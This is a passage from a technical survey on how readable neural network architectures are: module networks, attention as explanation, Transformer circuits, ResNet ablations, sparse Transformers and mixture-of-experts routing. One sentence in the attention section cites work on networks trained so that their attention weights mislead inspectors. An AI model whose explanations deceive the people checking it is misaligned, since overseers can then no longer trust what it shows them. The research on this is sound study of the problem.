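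In training, each X appeared with only $k$ partners Y, and the test used all the other pairs. With $k = 1$, the network trained on 144 questions and was tested on the remaining 4,896. Every version had about a million training examples, so the networks saw many pictures even when $k$ was small. Both objects in the question were always in the picture, and the pictures for "no" answers also contained decoys, so that a network could not succeed by checking only one object.

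Bahdanau and colleagues tested four general-purpose networks. Two failed to learn the task even when training included every pair. The other two were FiLM, a residual network in which the question rescales the features in each block, and MAC, which repeatedly applies attention to the question and the picture. Both were over 99% accurate when trained on all pairs. The table shows accuracy on new pairs, with the spread across random seeds where available. Guessing would give 50%.

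| Network | 1 partner, % | 2 partners, % | 18 partners, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules in a tree | Close to 100 | Close to 100 | Close to 100 |
| Modules in a tree, learned word assignment | 72.8 ± 16.0 | 97.2 ± 8.2 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |
| MAC (attention) | 86.3 ± 10.0 | 90.8 ± 4.3 | 99.5 ± 0.7 |
| FiLM (residual) | 65.3 ± 4.6 | – | About 98 in some runs |

The tree used three modules, one for each word of the question. Its success depended on how they were connected:

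$$\text{Tree: } s_1 = f_X(\text{image}), \quad s_2 = f_Y(\text{image}), \quad s_3 = f_R(s_1, s_2)$$

$$\text{Chain: } s_1 = f_X(\text{image}), \quad s_2 = f_Y(s_1), \quad s_3 = f_R(s_2)$$

The chain has the same modules but scored barely above chance on new pairs. It could learn all the questions when training included them, so it did not lack capacity. It probably failed because the module for Y receives the picture only after the module for X has processed it, so a new pair gives the Y module a kind of input it never had in training. In the tree, both modules receive the original picture, and the third module can compare two positions whichever objects are there. Giving every module in the chain access to the picture raised its accuracy to about the level of the general-purpose networks.

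One successful version of the tree used residual blocks as its modules, so residual connections do not prevent this kind of generalisation. Having modules is also not enough to guarantee it. The information each part receives matters most, as in Qian and colleagues' experiment with separate inputs.

### When the network has to learn the layout

The tree contains a lot of prior knowledge about the task, so Bahdanau and colleagues tried to have the network learn some of it. In one experiment, the network ran both the tree and the chain and averaged their answers, weighting the tree's answer by a learned probability $p$. With one partner per object and $p$ starting at 0.9, the network kept the tree and got less than 0.5% of new pairs wrong. When $p$ started at 0.1, it kept the chain and got 32% or 48% wrong, depending on the type of module.

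When $p$ started at 0.5, one type of module always settled on the tree. With residual modules, $p$ stayed at about 0.56, yet the network made only 1.6% errors. The tree half was about 99% accurate and the chain half about 60%, so the tree usually outweighed the chain's nearly random answers, though the average prediction was much less certain than a pure tree's. With 18 partners, the training data favoured the tree most clearly and the same network did settle on it, but this was also where the network least needed the right layout.

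Another experiment fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to attend to. With one partner, accuracy varied greatly between runs. To explain this, Bahdanau and colleagues measured how well the first two modules divided the objects between them:

$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X, Y\}} \; \max_{k \in \{1, 2\}} \; \frac{\alpha_{k,w}}{1 - \alpha_{k,R}}$$

Here $\alpha_{k,w}$ is module $k$'s attention to word $w$. Dividing by $1 - \alpha_{k,R}$ removes the effect of attention to the relation word. The score is 1 if one module attends to X and the other to Y, and 0 if both ignore the same object.

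Runs with a higher $\kappa$ generalised much better in the one-partner version. MAC showed a similar pattern. Three of its 15 runs had error rates of only about 0.5%, and in the successful runs separate units focused on X and on Y. So among networks that differ only in their random start, those that specialise more handle new pairs better, as one would expect if specialisation itself matters. Because $\kappa$ is computed from attention weights that a person can read, it could also help select a good run without testing any new pairs.

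This is only a correlation, however. When the researchers forced half of MAC's units to attend to X and half to Y, the network did worse than the successful runs. With two partners, many module networks also generalised well with a $\kappa$ of only about 0.6. Dividing the words cleanly isn't enough by itself, and it seems to help most when the training data are very limited.

A follow-up, *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), varied how many sub-tasks shared the same module. When each picture had two objects, separate modules for different sub-tasks generalised significantly better than one shared module. With five objects, both arrangements generalised almost perfectly, so more varied pictures again made the choice of structure matter less.

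### Do the modules do what their names promise?

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked the modules' intermediate answers against those of human annotators. In one dataset, NLVR2, the task is to judge whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. For "all the dogs are black", the network should find the dogs, pick out the black ones, and check that the two counts are equal. The researchers gave the network the correct layout, so any mistake came from the modules.

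For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. Precision is the share of the module's selected boxes that match an annotated one, and recall is the share of annotated boxes that it finds. The faithfulness score, $F_1$, combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If there are four dogs and a module selects three boxes, two of which contain different dogs, its precision is 0.67, its recall 0.5 and its $F_1$ 0.57.

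| Network | Accuracy, % | Mean $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided Transformer | 71.7 | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that only adds | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules with a counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with find and filter pretrained on correct boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with pretraining and isolated words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

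The best possible score was 0.89, because the network could choose only from boxes that an object detector had proposed. The most accurate module network had by far the least faithful modules. Its counter received the image features as well as the other modules' scores, so it could perform their functions itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless scores, but the counter still gave the correct answer, three. A counter that only adds up scores cannot make up for bad ones, so training puts more pressure on the find module to produce accurate scores.

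The word vectors could also give a module information meant for another module. They came from a Transformer that had processed the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" in "red car" could contain the colour. The find module might then select only red cars, leaving the filter module nothing to remove. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues hid the rest of the sentence when computing each module's input. This improved faithfulness but slightly reduced accuracy.

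The exact scores depend on the averaging method and on how strictly boxes must match. With more lenient matching, the flexible counter's network scored 0.25 and the most faithful network scored 0.62. But the difference between the two was large under every method.

The other dataset, DROP, contains questions about paragraphs of text. The researchers compared each module's attention with the passages it should have selected. The score is the sum of $-\log p_i$ over the correct passages, where $p_i$ is the attention on passage $i$, so lower is better. Extra training on the correct outputs of some modules improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 and barely changed performance on the questions (65.3 to 65.7). Removing the modules for sorting and comparing worsened the score to 8.4, since other modules then had to do the sorting and comparing.

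Some versions also had a module that could skip all the intermediate steps and answer directly. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced performance from 63.5 to 60.8. The module made the system better at the task but harder to explain, as did the recurrent network in Andreas and colleagues' system.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether faithful modules generalise better. For photographs, they held out long layouts, layouts with several filters, and layouts that combined two particular kinds of module. The faithful networks did no better in these tests, and the least faithful one tended to do best. In the text experiment, however, extra supervision of the modules raised performance from 32.3 to 78.3 when the network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then answered questions about minimums and "less than".

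Faithfulness may not have caused the large improvement on text, because the supervision also taught the network which intermediate results were correct, and finding the right numbers helps with minimums as well as maximums. The photograph experiments give more direct evidence about readability, because two of the three networks differed only in their counters. These experiments suggest that a readable module is not necessarily better at new combinations.

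### Can people predict the network's mistakes?

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) tested how readable people found two networks that answer questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They compared MAC with their own module network, which learns which module to use at each step.

Online workers looked at the parts of the picture and question that each network attended to at every step. For 200 examples per network, they rated how clear the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate test, they predicted whether the network's answer was right without seeing it. This test used 100 correct and 100 incorrect cases per network, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

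| Network | Clarity (1–4) | Failures and successes predicted, % | Accuracy on the task, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, with layouts supplied in training | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
| Modules, with learned layouts | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC (attention) | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. People found both module networks much clearer than MAC, but they predicted the mistakes of only one of them better than chance. That network's lead over MAC is 6 points, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about 22% of the time, assuming the predictions are independent. The study is therefore weak evidence that modules make mistakes easier to foresee.

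The network with the clearest steps was also the least predictable. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the supplied layouts without really using them to find the answer. If so, its explanations were persuasive but did not show how it reached its answers. The clarity ratings may also favour the module networks because MAC always displayed 12 steps, more than the module networks usually needed.

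### Newer networks on unseen combinations of attributes

These module networks are old, and newer general-purpose networks might now match them. To find out, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 networks on six image datasets. Each network predicted several attributes of a picture, such as an object's shape, size and colour, and its answer counted as correct only if every attribute was right.

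The researchers controlled how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures. If the test includes small blue cubes, for example, training in an easier version includes small cubes of other colours, large blue cubes and small blue balls, so every pair of attributes is familiar. In the hardest version where each attribute still appears in training, some test pictures share only one attribute with the closest training pictures. On two of the datasets, most networks were almost perfect in the easier versions but had difficulty in this one. This suggests that the networks often learn pairs of attributes together.

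Attention gave no clear advantage in the tests, which included two kinds of vision Transformer and several kinds of residual network. The best design not split into sub-networks was ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Pretraining on a large collection of photographs generally made results worse. Networks with a completely separate sub-network for each attribute did best, improving on ConvNeXt by 21% on average, but they needed up to seven times as many weights as the undivided network they were built from.

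Camposampiero and colleagues then designed "attribute invariant networks" to get most of this benefit more cheaply. For each attribute $i$, the network computes

$$f_i(x) = g_i(m(h_i(x)))$$

Each attribute has its own first layer $h_i$ and output layer $g_i$, but all attributes share the large middle part $m$. During training, a mistake about colour therefore updates the first layer for colour but not the one for shape. The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets in the hardest version, with an 18-layer residual network as the starting point.

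| Dataset | Residual network, % | Attribute invariant, % | Fully separate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

Across all six datasets, the average gain over the residual network was 23 points, with only 6% to 16% more weights. The reduction in computation is much smaller, because the shared part has to run once for each attribute.

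Every first layer here receives the whole picture, unlike the modules in Qian and colleagues' experiment, so separating the parts can help even when the wiring doesn't restrict their inputs. The designer still has to know the attributes and label them in the training data, and even the fully separate networks fail on about half of the new combinations in CLEVR. The paper's tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the modified networks are easier to inspect.

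### Language models that write the layout

*Visual Programming* (2022) introduced VisProg, in which a language model writes the layout as a short program that calls existing vision models and image tools. The modules don't need joint training, and the program records every intermediate result. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes such programs as transparent and verifiable records of reasoning.

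These records help people find faults. The VisProg researchers read about 100 of them for each task and found that wrong programs were the main source of errors on one dataset of questions about photographs, affecting 16% of examples. In a preliminary evaluation, *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributed 58% of errors to faulty program logic. By contrast, *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) found very few wrong programs in VisProg and attributed most errors to the vision models. Better language models may explain part of this difference, but the studies also used different systems and data.

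In one example from the 2025 paper, a program had to decide whether a picture contained a plastic laptop or chair. It correctly located the laptop, but the vision model then gave "no" a probability of 0.69 when asked whether the laptop was plastic. The record shows which step failed but not why, because the vision model is itself an undivided network. Inspection still identified the part that needed improving, since further training of the vision models corrected this answer and raised accuracy by 7% on one dataset and 26% on another.

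*PropTest* (2024) notes that some systems fall back on an end-to-end vision model when the program crashes. In that case, the program does not explain the answer. *VisualCoding* (2026) avoids this for the questions its programs can handle. It refines one program for a family of tasks, freezes it, and uses its valid outputs directly as the answers.

Many recent systems instead let a model call image tools and then write the answer itself. The model may ignore what the tools return, and *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code for visual tasks, calls faithful use of tools the main bottleneck. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in models that crop a picture to look for small objects. Among correct answers, the crops contained an object the question asked about in only 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner.

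Even a relevant crop does not prove that the model used it, since the model still has the full picture. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) adds a stricter check, in which another model has to answer the question from the visual evidence alone. This shows whether the evidence is sufficient, but the original model may still have relied on something else.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, with rewards for useful tool results as well as correct answers. Its rate of faithful tool use was roughly 1.3 to 2 times that of other tool-using models. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, this training raised average scores from 51.2 to 54.2 on reasoning tests and from 67.5 to 69.7 on perception tests. Rewarding readable steps can therefore improve performance. But a larger model judged each tool result to set the rewards, so CodeV also received extra information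 in training. The gains were smaller with a different judge. The tests were general ones that did not deliberately hold out combinations.

Rahman et al. (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, address the link more directly by checking whether each stated step matches the current picture and whether the model's behaviour changes when the evidence does. According to their title, this kind of faithfulness predicts performance on unfamiliar data. However, a more capable model could be better at both, so a fairer test would compare training runs of the same model, as Bahdanau and colleagues did with $\kappa$.

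## Reading the parts of trained attention and residual networks

A visual program is readable only down to the trained models it calls. To look inside those models, researchers have to work with whatever structure training produced. Most of them study the Transformer, which has both attention and residual connections, so it is easy to credit attention with advantages that come from the residual connections.

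### Where a head looks and what it copies

Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention heads in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to split a head into two circuits and read each one separately. It studied small language models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs.

The query-key circuit determines where the head looks. It computes the scores behind the attention weights $a_{ts}$, and in these models position $t$ scores only itself and earlier positions:

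$$\text{score}_{ts} = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$$

The output-value circuit determines what the head copies from there, by multiplying $x_s$ by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$. Each head $h$ then adds its result to the running vector:

$$x_t^{\text{new}} = x_t + \sum_h \sum_s a^h_{ts}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_s$$

In a one-layer model, $x_s$ depends only on the word (strictly, the token) at position $s$, so both circuits become tables of word pairs. The query-key table lists how strongly each word attends to each earlier word. The output-value table lists how much attending to a word raises or lowers the score of every possible next word. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression. The algorithm is fully understood, but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

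The tables can still reveal specific mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep ... in" and of "bay" after "keep ... at". Both "in" and "at" must then attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. They occur because the head's two circuits combine freely, which helps when every combination makes sense but does harm when only some do.

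With two layers, heads can build on one another. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. If "Barack Obama" appears early in a text, a first-layer head can record at "Obama" that the previous word was "Barack". When "Barack" appears again, a second-layer head attends to the position with that record and copies the word there. Because the rule only requires a match, it should in principle also work for word pairs that never appeared in training. The matching rule makes this mechanism readable and should also let it handle new combinations, but neither property causes the other.

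The output is even easier to read. If we fix the attention weights at their values from a particular run, the next-word scores in these models become an exact sum, with one term for every path through the heads. In full-size models, the last step rescales the running vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the split into contributions is only approximate. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses a linear approximation at this step. Fixing the attention weights also leaves unexplained why the heads attended to the positions they did. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that MLPs, which make up much of a normal Transformer, were far harder to understand.

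The additions in this analysis come from the residual connections, and the split into two circuits comes from attention. Residual image networks (ResNets) have the same running sum, but they apply a non-linear function either to the sum itself or each time a layer reads from it. A Transformer's layers read from the sum almost linearly, so one can multiply out the connection between any two layers. This makes a Transformer easier to decompose than a ResNet in this respect, but only because of how its residual connections work.

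### Attention weights as explanations

The two-circuit analysis requires some algebra, but anyone can display attention weights as a coloured map over a sentence. Barez and colleagues recount that Transformers prompted many such maps, followed by a dispute about whether the maps explain anything. The best-known experiments in that dispute used an older design, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions and then applies a single attention layer.

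Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested the first expectation by comparing the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across text classification datasets, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Agreement was similarly weak when they measured each word's importance by deleting it. But agreement with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer.

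To test the second expectation, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. They often succeeded. In one negative film review, the network had attended mainly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" left the prediction the same.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three positions would push the verdict by $-2$, $-2$ and $+1$ if each received all the attention. The weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give

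$$0.8(-2) + 0.1(-2) + 0.1(1) = -1.7$$

Swapping the first two weights also gives $-1.7$. The vector at "was" can be as negative as the one at "waste" because the recurrent network has already mixed information between neighbouring words. Jain and Wallace suspect this mixing is the cause, which would explain why the simpler network did better. Transformers also mix information between positions, so a weight in a late layer refers to a position, not necessarily to the word there.

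Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. The trained network computes its weights from the input, and there is no evidence that it could have produced the alternatives. The search also treated each text separately, which makes alternatives easy to find. A film review in the dataset has 179 tokens on average, and the network reduces them to one number, so many different weightings will give the same result.

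They therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. This was harder, but on all four datasets they found networks that performed about as well as the original with clearly different attention. The average distance from the original's attention was between 0.41 and 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69.

They also tested whether the attention weights pick out useful words by making a simple network that processes each word separately use weights taken from elsewhere. The table shows $F_1$ scores (higher is better).

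| Task | Original network | Original design, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
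| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task, so they carry information about which words matter. The imitators' weights worked much less well on three of the four tasks. This comparison is a little unfair, because the imitators' weights came from a setting that pushed attention even further from the original than the successful imitations had. On the diabetes task, the imitator itself scored only 0.690 at that setting.

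As the equal-weights column shows, learned attention improved the score by less than 0.01 on single-sentence sentiment and on two news datasets. If a network hardly depends on its attention weights, changing them will hardly change its output, so these datasets can't settle whether attention explains predictions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The alternative weights show that different attention maps can produce the same prediction, so a map cannot be the only possible account of that prediction. The network may still use the weights it computes. The simple network's success shows that the weights contain information about the task, but a map can highlight sensible words without accurately showing how the network uses them.

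In later work, the results depended on the task and the training. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations (2019)* describes networks whose actual weights, not hypothetical ones, could mislead someone who checks them. By contrast, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective (2022)* reports that training one network to imitate another did not produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Staying True to Your Word (2020)*, alternative weights were harder to find when the networks were also trained to predict hidden words.

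An attention map shows the result of the query-key circuit but not the output-value circuit. A head can attend strongly to a word and copy almost nothing from it, so multiplying each attention weight by what the head copies gives a better measure of the head's direct effect. Whether attention patterns can predict a network's behaviour and whether the two circuits can support proofs about it are separate questions.

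### What happens when a residual network loses a layer

Residual connections also let layers share or duplicate work. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) demonstrated this in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* by deleting parts of trained image networks. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution.

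They explain this by counting paths. Information can pass through each block or skip it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of these paths and leaves the other half intact, whereas VGG has only one path, which deleting any layer breaks. Deleting more blocks raised the error gradually, as removing members from an ensemble would. Even reordering the blocks raised it only gradually.

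Elhage and colleagues also expand a network into paths, but their expansion is exact once the attention weights are fixed, because everything else in their network is linear. The blocks of an image ResNet are not linear, so one can draw its paths but cannot simply add up what each would contribute alone. If a block squared its input, for example, an input of $1 + 2$ would give 9, but processing 1 and 2 separately and adding the results would give $1 + 4 = 5$.

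The comparison with VGG is also uneven, because one block is about 2% of the residual network's 54 blocks, whereas one layer is about 7% of VGG's 15 layers. And when VGG loses a layer, the next one receives a kind of input that it never had in training. VGG's collapse shows that it needs every layer in place, but not that each layer has a clear job. The residual result is more informative for inspection. If removing any one block barely changes accuracy, the test cannot locate the block that does a particular job, perhaps because no single block does it.

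Language models are a further complication because some layers respond to the loss of others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-weight Transformer completes factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's chosen word. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let later layers recompute theirs.

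One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its results. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. The following invented figures show how that can happen:

| Source of the contribution | Normal run | Attention layer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| The attention layer | +4 | 0 |
| A later attention layer | +1 | +2.5 |
| Later MLPs | −2 | −1 |
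| Total | +3 | +1.5 |

The layer directly adds 4 points to the chosen word's score, but replacing it lowers the score by only 1.5. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The later MLPs normally lowered the chosen word's score, and they lowered it less when it was already lower. These changes made up for only part of the loss. They appeared even though training had never switched off parts of the network at random, a common technique that would have encouraged the network to develop backups.

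An inspector needs both tests, because a removal test alone would underestimate the replaced layer and a list of direct contributions alone would miss the backup. These findings suggest that residual networks are hard to inspect. But the language model in which the compensation occurred is also built around attention, and its compensating layers were attention layers, so attention evidently doesn't prevent a network from duplicating work.

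### Rating single units in image networks

The comparisons so far concern whole layers, but two older studies of image networks rated single units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. It counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the regions that activated the unit overlapped enough with those outlined for that concept. ResNet-152, a residual network, had detectors for more distinct concepts than VGG and two other networks without residual connections. It also had more chances to produce a detector, because its last convolutional layer had 2,048 units against VGG's 512. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that residual networks are especially unreadable.

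Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used human judgments instead of outlines in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. This tests prediction, one of the four abilities that make up inspectability. The study covered nine networks, including residual networks and vision Transformers. None of the newer ones was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, a 2014 convolutional network with neither attention nor residual connections.

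Neither study supports simply ranking attention-based networks first, and the ranking seems to depend on what one tries to read. The more recent study, by Saha and colleagues, favours a Transformer over ResNets, but it measured how well directions in the networks' activity separate style from content, not whether single units are readable.

### The same architecture with fewer connections

Keeping the architecture fixed and changing something else is a more controlled way to test what makes a network readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training Transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, reducing the share they kept as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was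 nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that still performed well when every other part was frozen at its average activity. When a sparse model and an ordinary dense one predicted equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

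The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely:

1. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark but negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the "any mark" signal to find the position and copies the "which kind" signal from it.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching mark.

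The head's computation divides neatly into a query-key part and an output-value part. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, which gives some hope of finding such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits were less tidy. The components that track how deeply a list is nested have 283 connections, even without counting some components the description omits.

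Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. A larger network eases the trade-off between small circuits and good predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to explain the most capable models completely. They examined only three circuits closely, which they chose because they seemed simple.

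A small circuit may also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size. But the same search found a circuit of only about 30 parts for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10. The search seems able to assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do. Some parts also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model.

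One of Drori's tests checks whether the explanation itself generalises to new combinations. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", the model should continue with "him", to match the first name. The search for circuits used only sentences whose two names had different genders, where "match the first name" and "do the opposite of the second name" give the same answer. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it cannot have been relying on the second rule alone. Many of the extracted circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. Their small size and their accuracy on familiar combinations therefore did not show that they explained the model's behaviour on new ones.

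Drori blames the problem on the search method, not on sparse training. Drori also removed parts more harshly than Gao and colleagues did, setting them to zero instead of to their average. The problem may therefore be less severe in the original circuits. But it does mean that the factor of 16 measures how small a working circuit can be, which is not quite the same as how easy the model is to understand.

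The best evidence that Gao and colleagues understood one of their circuits is a prediction they checked on the complete model. The model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets, averaging the detector's output over all the text so far, and comparing the average with a threshold. If the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, then after 10 tokens a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list has 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment could cause it to close a flat list with two.

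Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The sparse model was much easier to read but no better at handling longer inputs, because it had learned to average where the task required counting. Being able to read the model helped people predict the failure, but fixing it would have required changing the training or the design.

Evidence on single weights avoids the problems of circuit searches. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe where in the text this mattered. One weight, for instance, matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from". To check a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. If it is right, the network should then work almost normally. They also did the reverse, which should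 leave the damage in place. If $L$ is the network's average prediction error, the share of the damage that a description recovers is

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{kept where it applies}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{removed everywhere}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

A description had to recover at least 75% of the damage, and its opposite could recover at most 25%. The description also could apply to no more than half of the text, because "everywhere" would otherwise meet the first two requirements for every weight.

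| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description, % | Passed reliably on new text, % |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on simple stories provide the cleanest comparison because both come from Drori and share an architecture. The percentages cover only non-zero weights, so they understate the difference for someone trying to understand a whole network. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so about 200 of every 10,000 weights in its MLPs are active. Of those, 19 have a reliable description and 181 do not. In the dense model, about 150 of every 10,000 have one and 9,850 do not. Sparse training mostly helps by leaving much less to explain. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what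 it computes, and most active weights in both sparse models lack one.

Removing weights after training may not have the same benefit as restricting them during training. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, pruned trained vision Transformers. The pruned models' circuits had about 2.5 times fewer connections but were not clearly easier to understand. This may be because pruning keeps the solution the dense network found, while a network trained under the restriction has to find one that needs few connections. That explanation is uncertain, because the two lines of work also use different kinds of data and remove different numbers of weights.

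All of these networks are Transformers with residual connections, but some are much easier to read than others, depending on how many connections they have and how they were trained. Architecture class therefore cannot fully explain readability. Sparse wiring is closer to structural modularity, except that training rather than a designer chooses which connections survive. Routing each word to a few experts also limits how much of a network is active at once. These experiments did not include an equally sparse residual network without attention, so it is still unclear how much attention contributes to readability.

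## Mixture-of-experts language models: whether experts can be explained

Weight-sparse Transformers are still research models, but another kind of sparsity is standard in commercial ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks in place of one large MLP, and each token uses only a few of them. All ten of the top-ranked language models with published architectures were mixture-of-experts models when Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) wrote *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. Designers chose this architecture mainly to save computation, so any gain in readability is a side effect.

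### How the router chooses experts

At each layer, the router multiplies a token's vector $x$ by a matrix $R$ to get one score per expert. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive weights $g_i$, which usually add up to one. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and $k = 2$. The router picks the first two and gives them weights of $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$ and 0.27. The model does not run the other two for this token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each of the 48 layers has 128 experts and uses eight per token.

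Each expert has its own weights but receives the token's whole vector. The architecture restricts only which tokens an expert receives, so two experts can learn the same function, or one expert can learn many.

Without a countermeasure, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, as it did in small modular networks. Designers therefore add load balancing, typically a penalty on uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified penalty for $N$ tokens and $E$ experts:

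$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{softmax}(R x_n) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

The penalty is zero when every expert has the same average weight. Suppose that all the vectors share a component $\mu$, so that $x_n = \mu + \xi_n$. If $\mu$ raised one expert's score above the others, that expert would get too many tokens. The penalty therefore pushes the router to give $\mu$ the same score for every expert, so that $\mu$ doesn't affect how the experts are ranked. Routing then depends on $\xi_n$, the part that differs between tokens.

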